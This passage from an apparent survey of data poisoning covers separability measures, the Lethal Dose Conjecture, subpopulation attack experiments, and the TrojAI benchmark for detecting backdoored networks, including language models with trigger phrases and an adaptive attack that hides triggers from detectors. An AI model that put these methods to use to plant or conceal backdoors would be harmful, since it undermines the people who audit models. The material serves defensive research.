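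Suya and colleagues caution that these correlations do not prove that the measures cause the difference. They began to test this on the digits 1 and 7 by letting pixel values in the poisoned images, which normally lie between 0 and 1, go up to 10. This lowered Sep/Size from 0.23 to 0.02 and left everything else unchanged. The increase in error grew steadily from 2.4 to 15.6 points. The poisoned images were no longer valid, but the experiment is good evidence that, for this dataset, a larger constraint set makes poisoning more damaging.

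To lower Sep/SD, they replaced images far from the boundary with copies of images close to it. Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55 and the increase in error rose to 8.1 points, but Sep/Size also fell, to 0.12. In the pixel experiment, an upper limit of 2 gave the same Sep/Size and an increase in error of only 3.6 points, so most of the remaining 4.5 points probably came from the lower Sep/SD.

The robustness of the digits 1 and 7 is only partly explained. Using a version of the upper limit with better-chosen weights, Suya and colleagues estimated that no attack at ρ = 3% could raise the error on this pair above about 20.1%. The best known attack reaches 3.6%. They suspect that the strongest possible attack falls well below the limit, but an undiscovered attack could be several times as damaging as the known ones.

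### Smaller constraint sets and better features

If the size of the constraint set matters, a defence that shrinks it should help. Suya and colleagues tested this on Enron with a filter that removes training points too far from the centre of their class, measured both in ordinary distance and along the line between the two class centres. The filter lowered the poisoned error from 34.8% to 28.8%, raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11, and left Sep/SD at 1.18.

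Sep/Size therefore rose about elevenfold, while the damage fell by only a fifth. With the filter, Enron's Sep/Size is close to the 0.14 of the digits 4 and 9, but its error still increases by 25.6 points, compared with 6.6 for the digits. This is probably because Enron's classes are poorly separated, which this kind of filter doesn't change. The filter worked better on Dogfish, where it cut the increase in error from 8.7 to 4.3 points. On the digits 1 and 7 at ρ = 10%, it cut the increase from 7.7 to 1.0 points.

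Better features can improve the separation between classes. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features from networks trained for different lengths of time. Features from better-trained networks had higher values of both ratios and made the classifiers harder to poison. The correlation between each ratio and the increase in error from poisoning was −0.98. But the networks' training data had included trucks and ships. When those classes were left out, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size.

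The measures are less useful for comparing different kinds of classifier. A deep network on CIFAR-10 had higher values of both ratios than a small network on MNIST, yet the best known attack raised its error by 13.7 points, compared with 9.6 for the small network.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The separability measures apply to linear classifiers and to attacks on overall error. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit for any learning method and a single test input. The conjecture is that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify the input reliably, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned points in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. If n is 500 and N is 50,000, the limit would be on the order of 100 points.

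The intuition is that when one point in every n is poisoned, a random sample of n points will usually contain some poison. The attacker in the conjecture knows the distribution of the clean data and can add or remove training points. An attack succeeds when the prediction is no more likely to be correct than a random guess among the classes.

Wang and colleagues prove the rule for two simple tasks with a finite number of inputs and for Gaussian classes with equal spread in every direction. In the Gaussian proof, the attacker makes the training data look like a sample from a slightly different model, in which the input belongs to another class. Any learner that would classify the input correctly under the altered model therefore misclassifies it under the real one.

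In the earlier example with means of −2 and +2, the share of training data the attacker must alter depends heavily on the input. To make the input 0.5 ambiguous, the attacker has to make the negative examples look as if their mean were −1, so that the input is 1.5 away from both means. The normal distributions with means −2 and −1 differ by about 38% of their probability, and half the training data is negative, so the attacker must alter about 19% of the training set. The share is only about 2% for the input 0.05 and about 48% for the input 2. These figures ignore the unspecified constant in the theorem.

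The conjecture also bears on Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence that splits the training set into many parts, trains a model on each part and takes a majority vote. Each added point affects only one part. If 400 of 500 models vote for the right class and 100 for another, the attacker has to add at least 150 points to change the result. A learner that needs half as much data allows twice as many parts, so the defence tolerates twice as many added points, which is the same N/n scaling as in the conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the defence is optimal up to a constant factor when it uses the most data-efficient learner.

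Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the models altered copies of their training images, which makes better use of limited data. The defence could then provably tolerate roughly twice as many poisoned points on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on a set of traffic sign images, at similar accuracy.

Suya and colleagues argue that the conjecture can greatly overestimate how much an attack can raise overall error. The attacker might be able to change the prediction for each of many inputs separately, but a single set of poisoned points has to work on all of them at once. In the one-dimensional example, moving the threshold to the right creates errors in the positive class but corrects some in the negative class. On CIFAR-10, the voting defence cannot guarantee any correct predictions when 0.5% of the data is poisoned, but the best known attack at ρ = 3% only lowers an ordinary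 network's accuracy from 95% to 81%.

The number n also does not reflect the constraint set. In the experiment with the digits 1 and 7, wider pixel limits made the poison much more damaging, although the clean data and therefore n stayed the same.

### The fewest label changes that alter one prediction

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies a weaker attacker, who can only change training labels and knows only that the victim uses a linear classifier. It defines the robustness of a prediction as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the target input the label the attacker wants. With 1,404 handwritten digits as training examples, changing two labels was enough for one image of a 0 to be classified as a 4.

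They prove that finding this number is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large dataset. Their tool instead calculates a lower and an upper limit. For the lower limit, it splits the training set into small parts, finds the exact number for each and adds the results. For the upper limit, it adds many copies of the target input with the attacker's label to the training set, trains a classifier and counts how many of the original training points that classifier gets wrong. Changing the labels of those points makes the classifier fit the whole training set.

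On 15 real datasets, the average upper limit ranged from about 1% of the training labels for the digits to about 31% for a set of loan applications. The lower limits were often close to zero. For the census data, the average upper limit was 2,542 labels out of 80,136 and the average lower limit was 87, so the true number is known only very roughly.

Even the correct number would not guarantee a successful attack, because the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, and the victim's training may produce a different one. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels their tool had identified and retrained, the new classifier gave the target the attacker's label in 17% of cases for the digits and 33% for the census data. The success rate was close to 100% on several datasets with much higher limits.

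Requiring the classifier to fit every label also inflates the number of label changes when the classes overlap. With 1,000 training points from the example with means of −2 and +2, about 23 points are on the wrong side of the best threshold before any attack, and all of their labels have to change. Classifying the input 0.5 as negative takes about 37 changes in total, so only 14 are due to the attack. Classifying the input 2 as negative takes about 250 in total.

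For backdoors, the corresponding minimum is the trigger's strength. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) uses two Gaussian classes, as *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* does. It defines a "budget curve", which gives the weakest trigger that reaches a chosen attack success rate for each share of poisoned data. Weaker triggers are harder to see, so the curve shows how visible the trigger must be when the attacker poisons a given share of the data.

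## 1,430 simulated datasets: which groups are easy to poison

Subpopulation attacks target one group, whereas the attacks in the previous section raise the overall error or change the prediction for a single input. Some groups are much easier to damage than others. Jagielski and colleagues attacked groups in the Adult census data by adding one poisoned point for every clean point in the group. The error rose by 47 percentage points in the worst-hit group, but by an average of 15 points across the ten worst-hit groups. They mostly used label flipping, a fairly weak attack that adds ordinary group members with the wrong label, and they did not look for the cause of the differences between groups.

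Rose and colleagues generated 1,430 datasets that range from very easy to impossible to classify. They then attacked thousands of groups with stronger methods and checked which properties the groups that were easy to poison had in common.

### The grid of datasets

The datasets come from scikit-learn's *make_classification*, the generator described in the first section. Isabelle Guyon designed the underlying algorithm to produce "Madelon", an artificial dataset for a 2003 feature-selection competition. Rose and colleagues used only two features so they could plot every dataset and attack in two dimensions.

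Each class is a single Gaussian cluster. The generator multiplies each cluster's points by a separate matrix of random numbers, which stretches and tilts the two clusters differently. Rose and colleagues varied two settings.

- **Class separation** takes 13 values from 0 to 3, in steps of 0.25. At 0, the two clusters lie on top of each other.
- **Label noise** takes 11 values from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. At 1, every label is a coin toss and no classifier can expect to beat 50%.

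This gives 143 combinations, and ten random seeds for each bring the total to 1,430 datasets. Each combination needs several seeds because the cluster shapes are random, and two long clusters may overlap at a separation where two compact ones would not.

### Forming groups and measuring difficulty

Rose and colleagues divided each dataset into 16 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearest of 16 centres and moves the centres until the clusters stop changing. The target group is the negatively labelled points in one cluster, and the attacker wants the classifier to label them positive. These groups have no meaning beyond their position, but they vary widely in size and in distance from the decision boundary.

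The procedure produced 22,880 clusters, of which 21,908 contained at least one negative point. In 9,591 of these groups, a linear support vector machine trained on clean data already misclassified at least half the points, so the attacker had nothing to do. That left 12,317 groups that needed poisoning.

The difficulty of a group is the smallest poisoning ratio ρ at which the trained classifier misclassifies at least half of the group. Rose and colleagues first required it to misclassify the whole group, but with that definition a few outliers often determined the result.

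When the labels are mostly noise, a small majority of one label can determine whether any groups remain after leaving out those that need no poison. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* (2022), an earlier interactive article by the same researchers, shows a dataset with purely random labels, 1,037 negative and 963 positive. The clean classifier labels every point negative, so it counts as correct on every group. With a small majority of positive labels, it would probably have labeled every point positive, and all 16 groups would have dropped out of the analysis.

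### Why the attacker needs a target model

An attacker has to decide where to put each poisoned point. One common method starts with candidate points and repeatedly shifts them in whatever direction does the most damage, but it often gets stuck at a mediocre solution. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020), the attacker first chooses a target model, a classifier that already gets the targeted group wrong, and then repeats a three-step search for poisoned points that lead the victim's training to that model.

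1. Train a classifier on the clean data and the poison added so far.
2. Find the point whose loss under this classifier exceeds its loss under the target model by the largest amount. The point can have any valid features and either label.
3. Add that point to the poison.

Each added point fits the target model better than it fits the current classifier. Suya and colleagues prove that, for support vector machines and similar classifiers, an attacker with enough points can bring the victim's classifier as close to the target model as they like. Rose and colleagues stopped each attack as soon as the classifier misclassified half the group.

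The clean data work against the attacker. Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss, and the target model has a higher loss on the clean data than the clean classifier has. The poison must make up this difference. Suppose the target model's total loss on the clean data is 300 higher, and no single point can favour the target by more than 5. The attacker then needs at least 60 poisoned points. (The exact bound also includes the penalty that training places on large weights.)

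A good target model therefore misclassifies the group while keeping its loss on the clean data as low as possible. Rose and colleagues attacked one group using two different target models. The attack succeeded with 87 poisoned points using the better target but took 647 using the worse one, because much of the poison then went into reproducing mistakes unrelated to the group. According to the 2022 article, a good target can rotate the boundary so that it misclassifies the group and little else, while a poor one can shift the whole boundary without rotating it.

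Nobody knows the best target model in advance, so Rose and colleagues searched for it in three phases.

- **First phase.** They trained candidate targets on data with flipped labels, aiming for error rates on the group from 50% to 100%. They kept the candidates with the lowest loss on the clean data and ran the attack on each.
- **Second phase.** They ran the attack again, with the poisoned classifiers from the first phase as the new targets.
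- **Third phase.** They tried the KKT attack, an earlier method that aims to reproduce a target model exactly with only two distinct poisoned points, one for each class.

The smallest successful set of poisoned points from any phase determines the group's difficulty.

### Noisy data are easy to poison everywhere

Groups are harder to poison, on average, when the classes are better separated, and easier when there is more label noise. When the clean classifier's accuracy is 70% or less, most groups are easy to poison, and the difficulty varies little between them. Rose and colleagues show four groups from one poorly separated dataset, and even the hardest needs only 70 poisoned points for 2,000 clean ones, or 3.5%. On such data, many other classifiers do almost as well as the clean one, so a little poison is enough for one of them to replace it.

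When the clean accuracy is above 70%, difficulty varies much more. In one well-separated dataset, the four groups shown as illustrations range from just over 5% to just under 36%, though others may fall outside that range. Two of the four look almost the same by the usual measures. The clean classifier gets every point in both right, and they are similar in size and distance from the boundary. Yet one takes only half as many poisoned points to attack as the other.

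A group at the edge of its cluster is easy to poison, because a small turn of the boundary can cut it off from the other negative points. A group in the middle is hard to poison, because any straight line that misclassifies it also misclassifies many of the points around it. One such group in the 2022 article needed more than 800 poisoned points to misclassify. The pattern is weaker in the dataset with random labels, but groups near the centre are still somewhat harder to poison.

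### What predicts difficulty

Rose and colleagues compared how difficult each group was to poison with four properties: its size, the clean classifier's accuracy and loss on it, and the model loss difference. The last is the gap in loss on the clean training data between the clean classifier and the best available target model. Only the model loss difference correlated strongly with difficulty.

The earlier one-dimensional example, with class means of −2 and +2, shows why groups closer to the decision threshold are easier to poison. Suppose training can only move the threshold, which starts at 0. To make the model misclassify half of the negative inputs around −0.5, the attacker has to move the threshold to −0.5, which raises the average hinge loss on clean data from 0.083 to 0.114. To do the same to the negative inputs around −2, the attacker has to move it to −2, which puts half of the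 negative class on the wrong side and raises the loss to 0.542. The first attack requires a poisoning ratio of about 12% and the second about 42%.

With one feature, a group's distance from the threshold determines how hard it is to poison. With two features, the boundary can also rotate, so two groups at the same distance can differ greatly in how much an attack on them must damage the rest of the data. The clean classifier's accuracy and loss on a group depend mainly on the group's distance from the boundary. Like the group's size, they don't reflect the data around it.

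The strong correlation is partly built into the analysis, though. The lower bound on the number of poisoned points grows with the loss difference, so the theory already predicts that groups with a larger loss difference need more poisoned points. The loss difference and the difficulty also rely on the same collection of target models. If that collection contains no good target for some group, both figures are too high, which strengthens the correlation. Some of the correlation may reflect differences between datasets rather than groups, since target models are further from the clean classifier when the classes are well separated.

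A defender would first check a group's size, accuracy and loss, but none of these reliably indicates on its own how easy the group is to poison. Rose and colleagues did not test combinations, which might do better.

### The same attacks on census data

Rose and colleagues repeated the attacks on the Adult dataset, where a classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, to test whether these results depend on the simulation. Each group consisted of the lower earners who shared chosen values for up to three attributes, such as occupation, sex and education. The table compares the two experiments.

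| | Simulated data | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2 | 57 |
| Groups | 21,908 | 4,338 |
| Groups already misclassified | 9,591 | 1,602 |
| Groups that needed poisoning | 12,317 | 2,736 |
| Smallest attack found in the first phase | 8,581 (70%) | 2,733 (99.9%) |
| Smallest attack found in the second phase | 3,736 (30%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Smallest attack found with KKT | 0 | 0 |

On the Adult dataset, difficulty again varied widely and correlated strongly with the loss difference but not with the other three properties. Because Adult is a single dataset, differences between datasets cannot explain this correlation. In the 2022 article, the attack on people who had never married took 1,490 poisoned points, or 9.5% of the 15,682 training points. The attack on divorced craft and repair workers took 281, or 1.8%. The clean classifier made no errors on either group.

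The second phase of the attack found the smallest attack for almost a third of the simulated groups but for only three of the census groups, and Rose and colleagues do not know why. The two experiments differ in the number of features, the way the groups were formed and the penalty on large weights, which was 180 times as strong for the Adult census data. Any of these differences could explain the result.

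Because the census groups also have readable descriptions, Rose and colleagues looked for a more intuitive predictor. They defined a group's "ambient positivity" as the share of people earning more than $50,000 among everyone who fits its description, such as all female clerical workers. Among groups of similar size on which the clean classifier made no errors, those with higher ambient positivity tended to be easier to attack. The high earners nearby already have the label that the attacker wants, so misclassifying the group hurts the classifier's performance on the clean data less.

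Difficulty still varied a lot among similar groups with an ambient positivity between 0.2 and 0.3. For example, two groups of female clerical workers differed only in their recorded relationship status. The difficulty was 7% for those listed as "not in family" and 2% for those listed as "unmarried", a gap no one would expect from these descriptions.

### How close the attacks come to the minimum

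Every difficulty figure is an upper bound. When an attack succeeds with 87 points, a better one might still need fewer. The previous section gave a formula for the optimal attack on overall error in one dimension, but no such formula exists for these groups.

For most groups, the measured difficulty was close to the lowest of the lower bounds for the target models that Rose and colleagues tried. Better ways of reaching those targets would therefore make the attacks only slightly smaller, and any large improvement would have to come from better targets. On the simulated data, the second phase produced a smaller attack than the first for 30% of the groups, which suggests that better targets are often available.

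If the estimates were too high by a similar factor for every group, the ranking of groups would still be right. But the search for targets may work less well for groups in the middle of a cluster, which would make the measured range of difficulty wider than the true range.

Exact answers are available only for much smaller problems, because calculating them often becomes intractable on larger ones. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) calculates optimal attacks on linear models. One attack alters 50 training examples in a diabetes dataset, and another flips five labels in Halfmoons, a simulated dataset of two interlocking crescents. A grid of very small simulated datasets could show how far the usual attacks are from the optimum.

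### Classifiers with curved boundaries

The protection a central group gets from its neighbours depends on the boundary being straight. *Fragile Giants* tested this on another simulated dataset with two features and several Gaussian groups. It flipped two thirds of the labels in one group and trained classifiers of different sizes. The linear boundary of a logistic regression barely moved, because nearby groups with correct labels held it in place. A neural network with two layers of 300 units bent its boundary around the poisoned group.

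Real data showed a similar pattern. In a task to recognise toxic online comments, one group consisted of 314 harmless comments that mentioned Buddhists. Poisoning reduced accuracy on this group by 2 percentage points for the smallest language model and by 82 for a larger one.

In the extreme case, a classifier gives each group the most common label among that group's training points. An attacker can then poison a group by flipping just over half of its labels, wherever the group lies. The number of poisoned points needed would depend on the group's size, which did not predict difficulty for linear classifiers.

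*Fragile Giants* did find a link with size, but in the other direction, with larger groups generally suffering more damage and the smallest hardly affected. This does not directly contradict Rose and colleagues, who measured the poison against the whole training set. *Fragile Giants* poisoned a fixed share of each group, so larger groups received more poison.

Difficulty also varies between individual images. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran 900 targeted attacks on aeroplane images from CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training data poisoned. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in every trial and 17% worked in fewer than 40% of trials.

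For these images, accuracy did help predict how hard they were to poison. Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data from different random starting points and recorded how often each image got the right label during training. Attacks on images the networks often got wrong succeeded 94% of the time. For images they consistently got right, the rate was as low as 47% for some target classes. This measure has no real equivalent for a linear support vector machine, because training one leads to the same classifier from any starting point.

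## TrojAI: finding backdoored models trained on artificial traffic signs

In the benchmarks covered so far, researchers attack a classifier or its training data and measure the damage. Someone who downloads or buys a finished classifier needs to know whether it already has a backdoor. This is hard to find out because they can't see the training data, they don't know what a trigger would look like, and a backdoored classifier works normally on ordinary inputs. A US government programme called TrojAI, short for "Trojans in Artificial Intelligence", built a benchmark for this problem. Its organisers trained thousands of networks, planted backdoors in about half of them, and had research teams write software to identify the backdoored ones.

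The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in 2019 and started it in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) wrote software for planting backdoors. The funded teams included groups from SRI International, Purdue University and Indiana University, and outsiders could also enter. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives a total of 19,264 models across all rounds.

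Each item in this benchmark is a trained network, labelled "clean" or "poisoned". A detector receives a network, often with a few clean example inputs, and returns the probability that the network contains a backdoor. Because every item requires a training run, the test sets are small. The first round had 100 hidden test models. If a detector classifies 90% of them correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is 3 percentage points, so small differences between detectors are weak evidence that one is better.

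### How the images are made

In the early rounds, the networks classified artificial traffic signs. The organisers placed a sign on a photograph of a street, for example one from Cityscapes, a collection of urban road scenes. To poison an image, they added a trigger, such as a red polygon, and changed the label. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a few extra stop signs that have yellow squares on them and are labelled "speed limit sign".

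*The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) describes the APL software that automates this kind of work. The software treats the background, the sign and the trigger as separate pieces, and its tools can make a poisoned road scene in four steps.

1. Choose a background and a sign, and rotate or resize the sign at random.
2. Add a trigger to the sign or the background. The built-in shapes include a solid rectangle, a random pattern that looks like a QR code, and a backwards Greek lambda. The trigger can also be one of four Instagram-style colour filters.
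3. Paste the sign onto the background at a fixed or random position.
4. Record the true label, the label to use in training, and whether the image contains a trigger.

Because the images are simulated, the organisers can make as many correctly labelled ones as they need, even of signs that are rare in photographs. They can also put the same sign on many backgrounds, with and without a trigger. However, they add the triggers digitally. A later section covers triggers in physical scenes.

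The organisers can also vary when a trigger works. A global trigger makes the network assign any sign to the target class. A class-conditional trigger affects only one source class, so a red polygon might turn class 2 into class 3 but leave class 5 alone. To stop the network from assigning every sign with a polygon to class 3, the organisers also put polygons on signs of other classes and kept their correct labels. Some triggers work only in one position, such as the bottom left of the sign, and others only in one colour. Filter triggers change the whole image, which makes them harder to find for detectors that search for a small patch.

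One network can contain up to four triggers. Two of them can share a source class but have different target classes, if the network can distinguish the triggers.

### Checking that the backdoor works

Training on poisoned images doesn't always produce a working backdoor, so Karra and colleagues measure performance on three sets of test images: clean images, images with the trigger, and clean images from the class under attack. A backdoored network has to do well on all three. The third set identifies networks that have become bad at recognizing the attacked class. For example, a network that classifies every 4 as a 5 would pass the trigger test even if the trigger had no effect.

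They tried the software on handwritten digits, with triggers meant to make a network read a 4 as a 5. They trained 15 networks for each of 144 combinations of settings, or 2,160 in all, and kept those that passed a 95% accuracy threshold. When the backwards lambda trigger was always upright and in the same place, at least 11 of the 15 networks passed at every setting. When its position varied, 13 or 14 passed at a poisoning level of 5%, but only 2 at 50%. The higher level probably made the networks misread clean digits too.

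Karra and colleagues then ran Neural Cleanse, an early detector that reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and looks for one that stands out. It flagged only about 18% of the networks. All the networks were trained on poisoned data, so the experiment didn't measure how often Neural Cleanse flags clean ones.

The programme also rejected networks whose accuracy or attack success rate fell below its standards. These are among the unreleased models collected in the Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, along with others that, according to the collection, were extras. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 leftover models, more than the programme released. Because of the rejections, the benchmark favours accurate networks with reliable backdoors. Results on these may not apply to a backdoor that works only half the time, which an attacker might accept.

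### Hidden models and scoring

For each round, the organisers published a set of training models and said which ones were poisoned. They kept a second set, the test models, on NIST's computers. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, and NIST ran them without network access and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The organisers withheld the test models because they wanted automatic tools, and people with copies of the models could have examined them by hand.

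Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they could gradually tune a detector to the test models without seeing them. To check for this, the organisers kept a third, "holdout" set in most rounds. IARPA also describes an analysis after each round to find the conditions under which the detectors work.

The first main score was cross-entropy, where lower is better. For a single model, it is −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector gave the correct answer. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. At 90% confidence, a correct answer scores 0.11 and a wrong one scores 2.30. The penalty for a wrong answer given with complete certainty is infinite, so teams learned to keep their probabilities away from 0 and 1.

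Reese and colleagues explain that many early detectors separated clean from poisoned models fairly well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities, which teams spent a lot of time correcting. The programme therefore switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In round 2, a detector from Indiana University had an AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times that of always answering 50%.

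### From traffic signs to language models

The first four rounds used traffic signs. Round 1 had 1,000 training models built on three network architectures. The programme then moved to text tasks, such as classifying passages as positive or negative, and later to object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object in an image. A trigger could make such a network miss an object, mislabel it, put its box in the wrong place or detect one that isn't there. In one example, a patch on a zebra makes the network miss that zebra but still detect the others.

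The second object detection round included real aerial images from the DOTA dataset and artificial scenes built from Cityscapes. Other rounds covered malware detectors, agents that learn by trial and error, and, from 2024, large language models.

The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each of the two main types of detector in ten of the rounds. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger, and weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in the network's weights. A dash means no reported score.

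| Round | Task | Training models | Hidden test models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (June 2020) | Traffic signs | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 | – |
| 2 (August 2020) | Traffic signs | 1,104 | 144 | 0.91 | – |
| 3 (December 2020) | Traffic signs | 1,008 | 288 | 0.92 | – |
| 4 (February 2021) | Traffic signs | 1,007 | 288 | 0.93 | – |
| 5 (March 2021) | Sentiment of text | 1,656 | 504 | 0.95 | – |
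| 9 (January 2022) | Several language tasks | 210 | 420 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 10 (August 2022) | Object detection | 144 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 (September 2022) | Traffic signs | 288 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 13 (February 2023) | Object detection | 121 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 19 (April 2024) | Language models | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | – |

The organisers meant the rounds to get harder, so a steady score across rounds may still reflect better detectors. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially on the larger models of later rounds, but weight analysis did better in round 11.

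### Reconstructing the trigger

A trigger inversion method starts with clean images of one class and searches for a small change that makes the network assign all of them to another class. The search follows the gradient, as the attack on the spheres does, but looks for one change that works on many images. This usually takes a large change in a clean network, but in a backdoored one the search often finds a small pattern because the planted trigger already causes the misclassification.

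The search is slow because the source and target classes are both unknown. K-Arm, a method from the Purdue team, starts with many possible targets and then concentrates on those where the pattern is small or shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. In object detection, the search also has to cover many possible boxes. Existing methods took about 50 hours per model in round 10, where the limit was 10 minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN narrowed down the boxes during the search and finished in a few hundred seconds.

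False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme because clean networks also have weak spots where a small patch changes the prediction, and these closely resemble planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans". The organisers tried to reduce them by making the networks very accurate and, in rounds 3 and 4, by using adversarial training. Natural trojans had been common in round 2, when the networks had no such training.

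Another Purdue method, Ex-Ray, tries to separate the two kinds. It finds the internal features that distinguish two classes on clean images and compares them with the features that the reconstructed trigger changes. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger probably just makes one class look like the other, so Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding Ex-Ray to three existing detectors improved their accuracy by 2% to 41%.

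Whether a natural trojan should count as a false alarm depends on the purpose. The benchmark labels the network clean because nobody planted a trojan in it, but an attacker who finds the weak spot can still exploit it.

### Reading the weights

Weight analysis examines a network's weights without running it on any images. A typical method calculates simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean, spread and largest values, and trains an ordinary classifier on the published models to tell clean from poisoned. In one of the rounds with agents trained by trial and error, this took about ten minutes in total for all the models and had an AUC of 0.99.

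A method from the University of California San Diego looks for traces that a backdoor can leave in a model's final layer, which has one row of weights for each class. A global trigger has to send inputs from every class to the target class, so the target's row must respond to a much wider range of features than the others. In many networks these features are never negative, so the row accumulates unusually large positive weights. The method adds up each row and tests whether one total is an outlier.

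This works less well when a trigger affects only one source class, because the model then assigns triggered images from only that class to the target class. Larger networks are also harder to check, since the backdoor can be spread over many small changes to their weights. For a fixed dataset and trigger type, one weight-based detector became less accurate as the networks grew.

### Whether detectors learn how the models were made

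Results from the programme show a real risk that a detector trained on a set of published models will learn patterns specific to how those models were made. It would then do well on hidden models from the same source and poorly on models from other sources.

One weight-based detector learns which individual weights, identified by position, differ between clean and poisoned models. This makes sense only if a weight in a given position does the same job in every network. Networks that start from the same pretrained model mostly keep its arrangement, but the internal units of networks that start from random weights can end up in any order. The detector was compared with a version that first sorts the weights in each block by size, which discards their positions.

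| Networks | Starting weights | AUC by position | AUC after sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 11, ResNet | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI round 11, vision transformer | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Handwritten digits, small network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| German traffic signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last three rows come from a separate contest, the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. On the digits and German signs, the detector was no better than guessing until the weights were sorted. In round 11, sorting made the detector worse, so much of its success there depended on the shared arrangement. The problem did not arise on CIFAR-100.

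Relying on a shared starting point can be legitimate, because many developers fine-tune public models. An attacker could download one, add a backdoor and upload it under a similar name, and a buyer who recognises the original could compare the two. But the detector's near-perfect score in round 11 doesn't apply to networks trained from scratch.

In the two object detection rounds, the same weight-based detector's AUC fell from 0.96 in round 10 to at most 0.56 in round 13. Round 10 used one dataset and two architectures, whereas round 13 used several datasets and more architectures. The AUC of ODSCAN, which searches for a trigger in each network separately, fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. The rounds also differed in other ways, but these results are consistent with the weight-based detector having learned features specific to round 10.

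Poisoning was easier to spot in the first language models. The organisers had fine-tuned them on fixed trigger phrases and responses, such as the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". Given only the word "mercury", a poisoned model would continue with "laboratory thermometer" because it had seen the phrase so often during fine-tuning.

A Purdue detector called BAIT exploits the same kind of memorisation in the response. It tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of a response and checks whether the rest follows with unusually high probability. It had a perfect AUC in round 19, as did an SRI method that measures memorisation. Neither method reconstructs the trigger. The hidden test set had only 12 models, so even a perfect score leaves the detectors' true error rates very uncertain.

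The organisers then made the responses less predictable. A fixed phrase still activates the backdoor, but the model now answers the question correctly, then advertises a related fictional product. It writes a new advertisement each time, so there is no single memorised sentence to find. Despite the perfect scores in round 19, Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

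### The organisers' responses

The organisers took several steps to make such shortcuts less useful. Where possible, they trained each network from scratch with a different random seed, which made weight analysis harder. This wasn't practical for large language models. They also reduced the number of published training models, sometimes to one clean and one poisoned model. For official results, they required detectors that could be retrained on a new collection of models.

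They also tested the detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three rounds. Many did well only on their own round. Detectors from a team led by Perspecta and Purdue gradually became more general. None of the team's round 3 entries worked well on round 4, but some of its round 4 entries also did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3. SRI's round 4 detectors worked well on round 4 but not on rounds 2 or 3.

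In round 4, the organisers compared each detector's results on the training, test and holdout models. Three early entries from the Perspecta and Purdue team did very well on the training models but poorly on the other two sets, a clear sign of overfitting. The team's next entry did worse on the training models but better on both of those sets. In the cases the organisers examined, detectors did not do significantly better on the test models than on the holdout models, so repeated submissions don't seem to have revealed much about the test set.

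These checks can identify a detector that has memorised its training models or is tuned to a single round, but they can't rule out that it relies on features common to all the organisers' models, because the holdout models come from the same process and all three rounds used artificial traffic signs. Testing for that would require backdoored models made by people who had no part in the benchmark. The BAIT researchers partly did this when they tested BAIT on 110 language models they had fine-tuned themselves and three commercial ones they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Its average AUC across these and the TrojAI models was 0.98, but the same researchers had designed both the detector and most of the test.

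Testing on a fixed set of models also doesn't measure how well a detector works against an attacker who adapts to it. GRASP, an attack that some of the programme's own researchers designed, changes how a network's output varies around inputs with the trigger, so that gradient searches no longer find the trigger but the backdoor still works. A detector with a high AUC on existing models may therefore fail against an adaptive attack.

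### Removing the backdoor

In its second phase, the programme also tested methods for repairing poisoned networks. It scored each repair by its fidelity, which is the fractional reduction in attack success rate multiplied by the fraction of accuracy that remains. If a repair lowers the success rate from 90% to 30% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, its fidelity is 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.63. For clean networks, fidelity is just the fraction of accuracy that remains.

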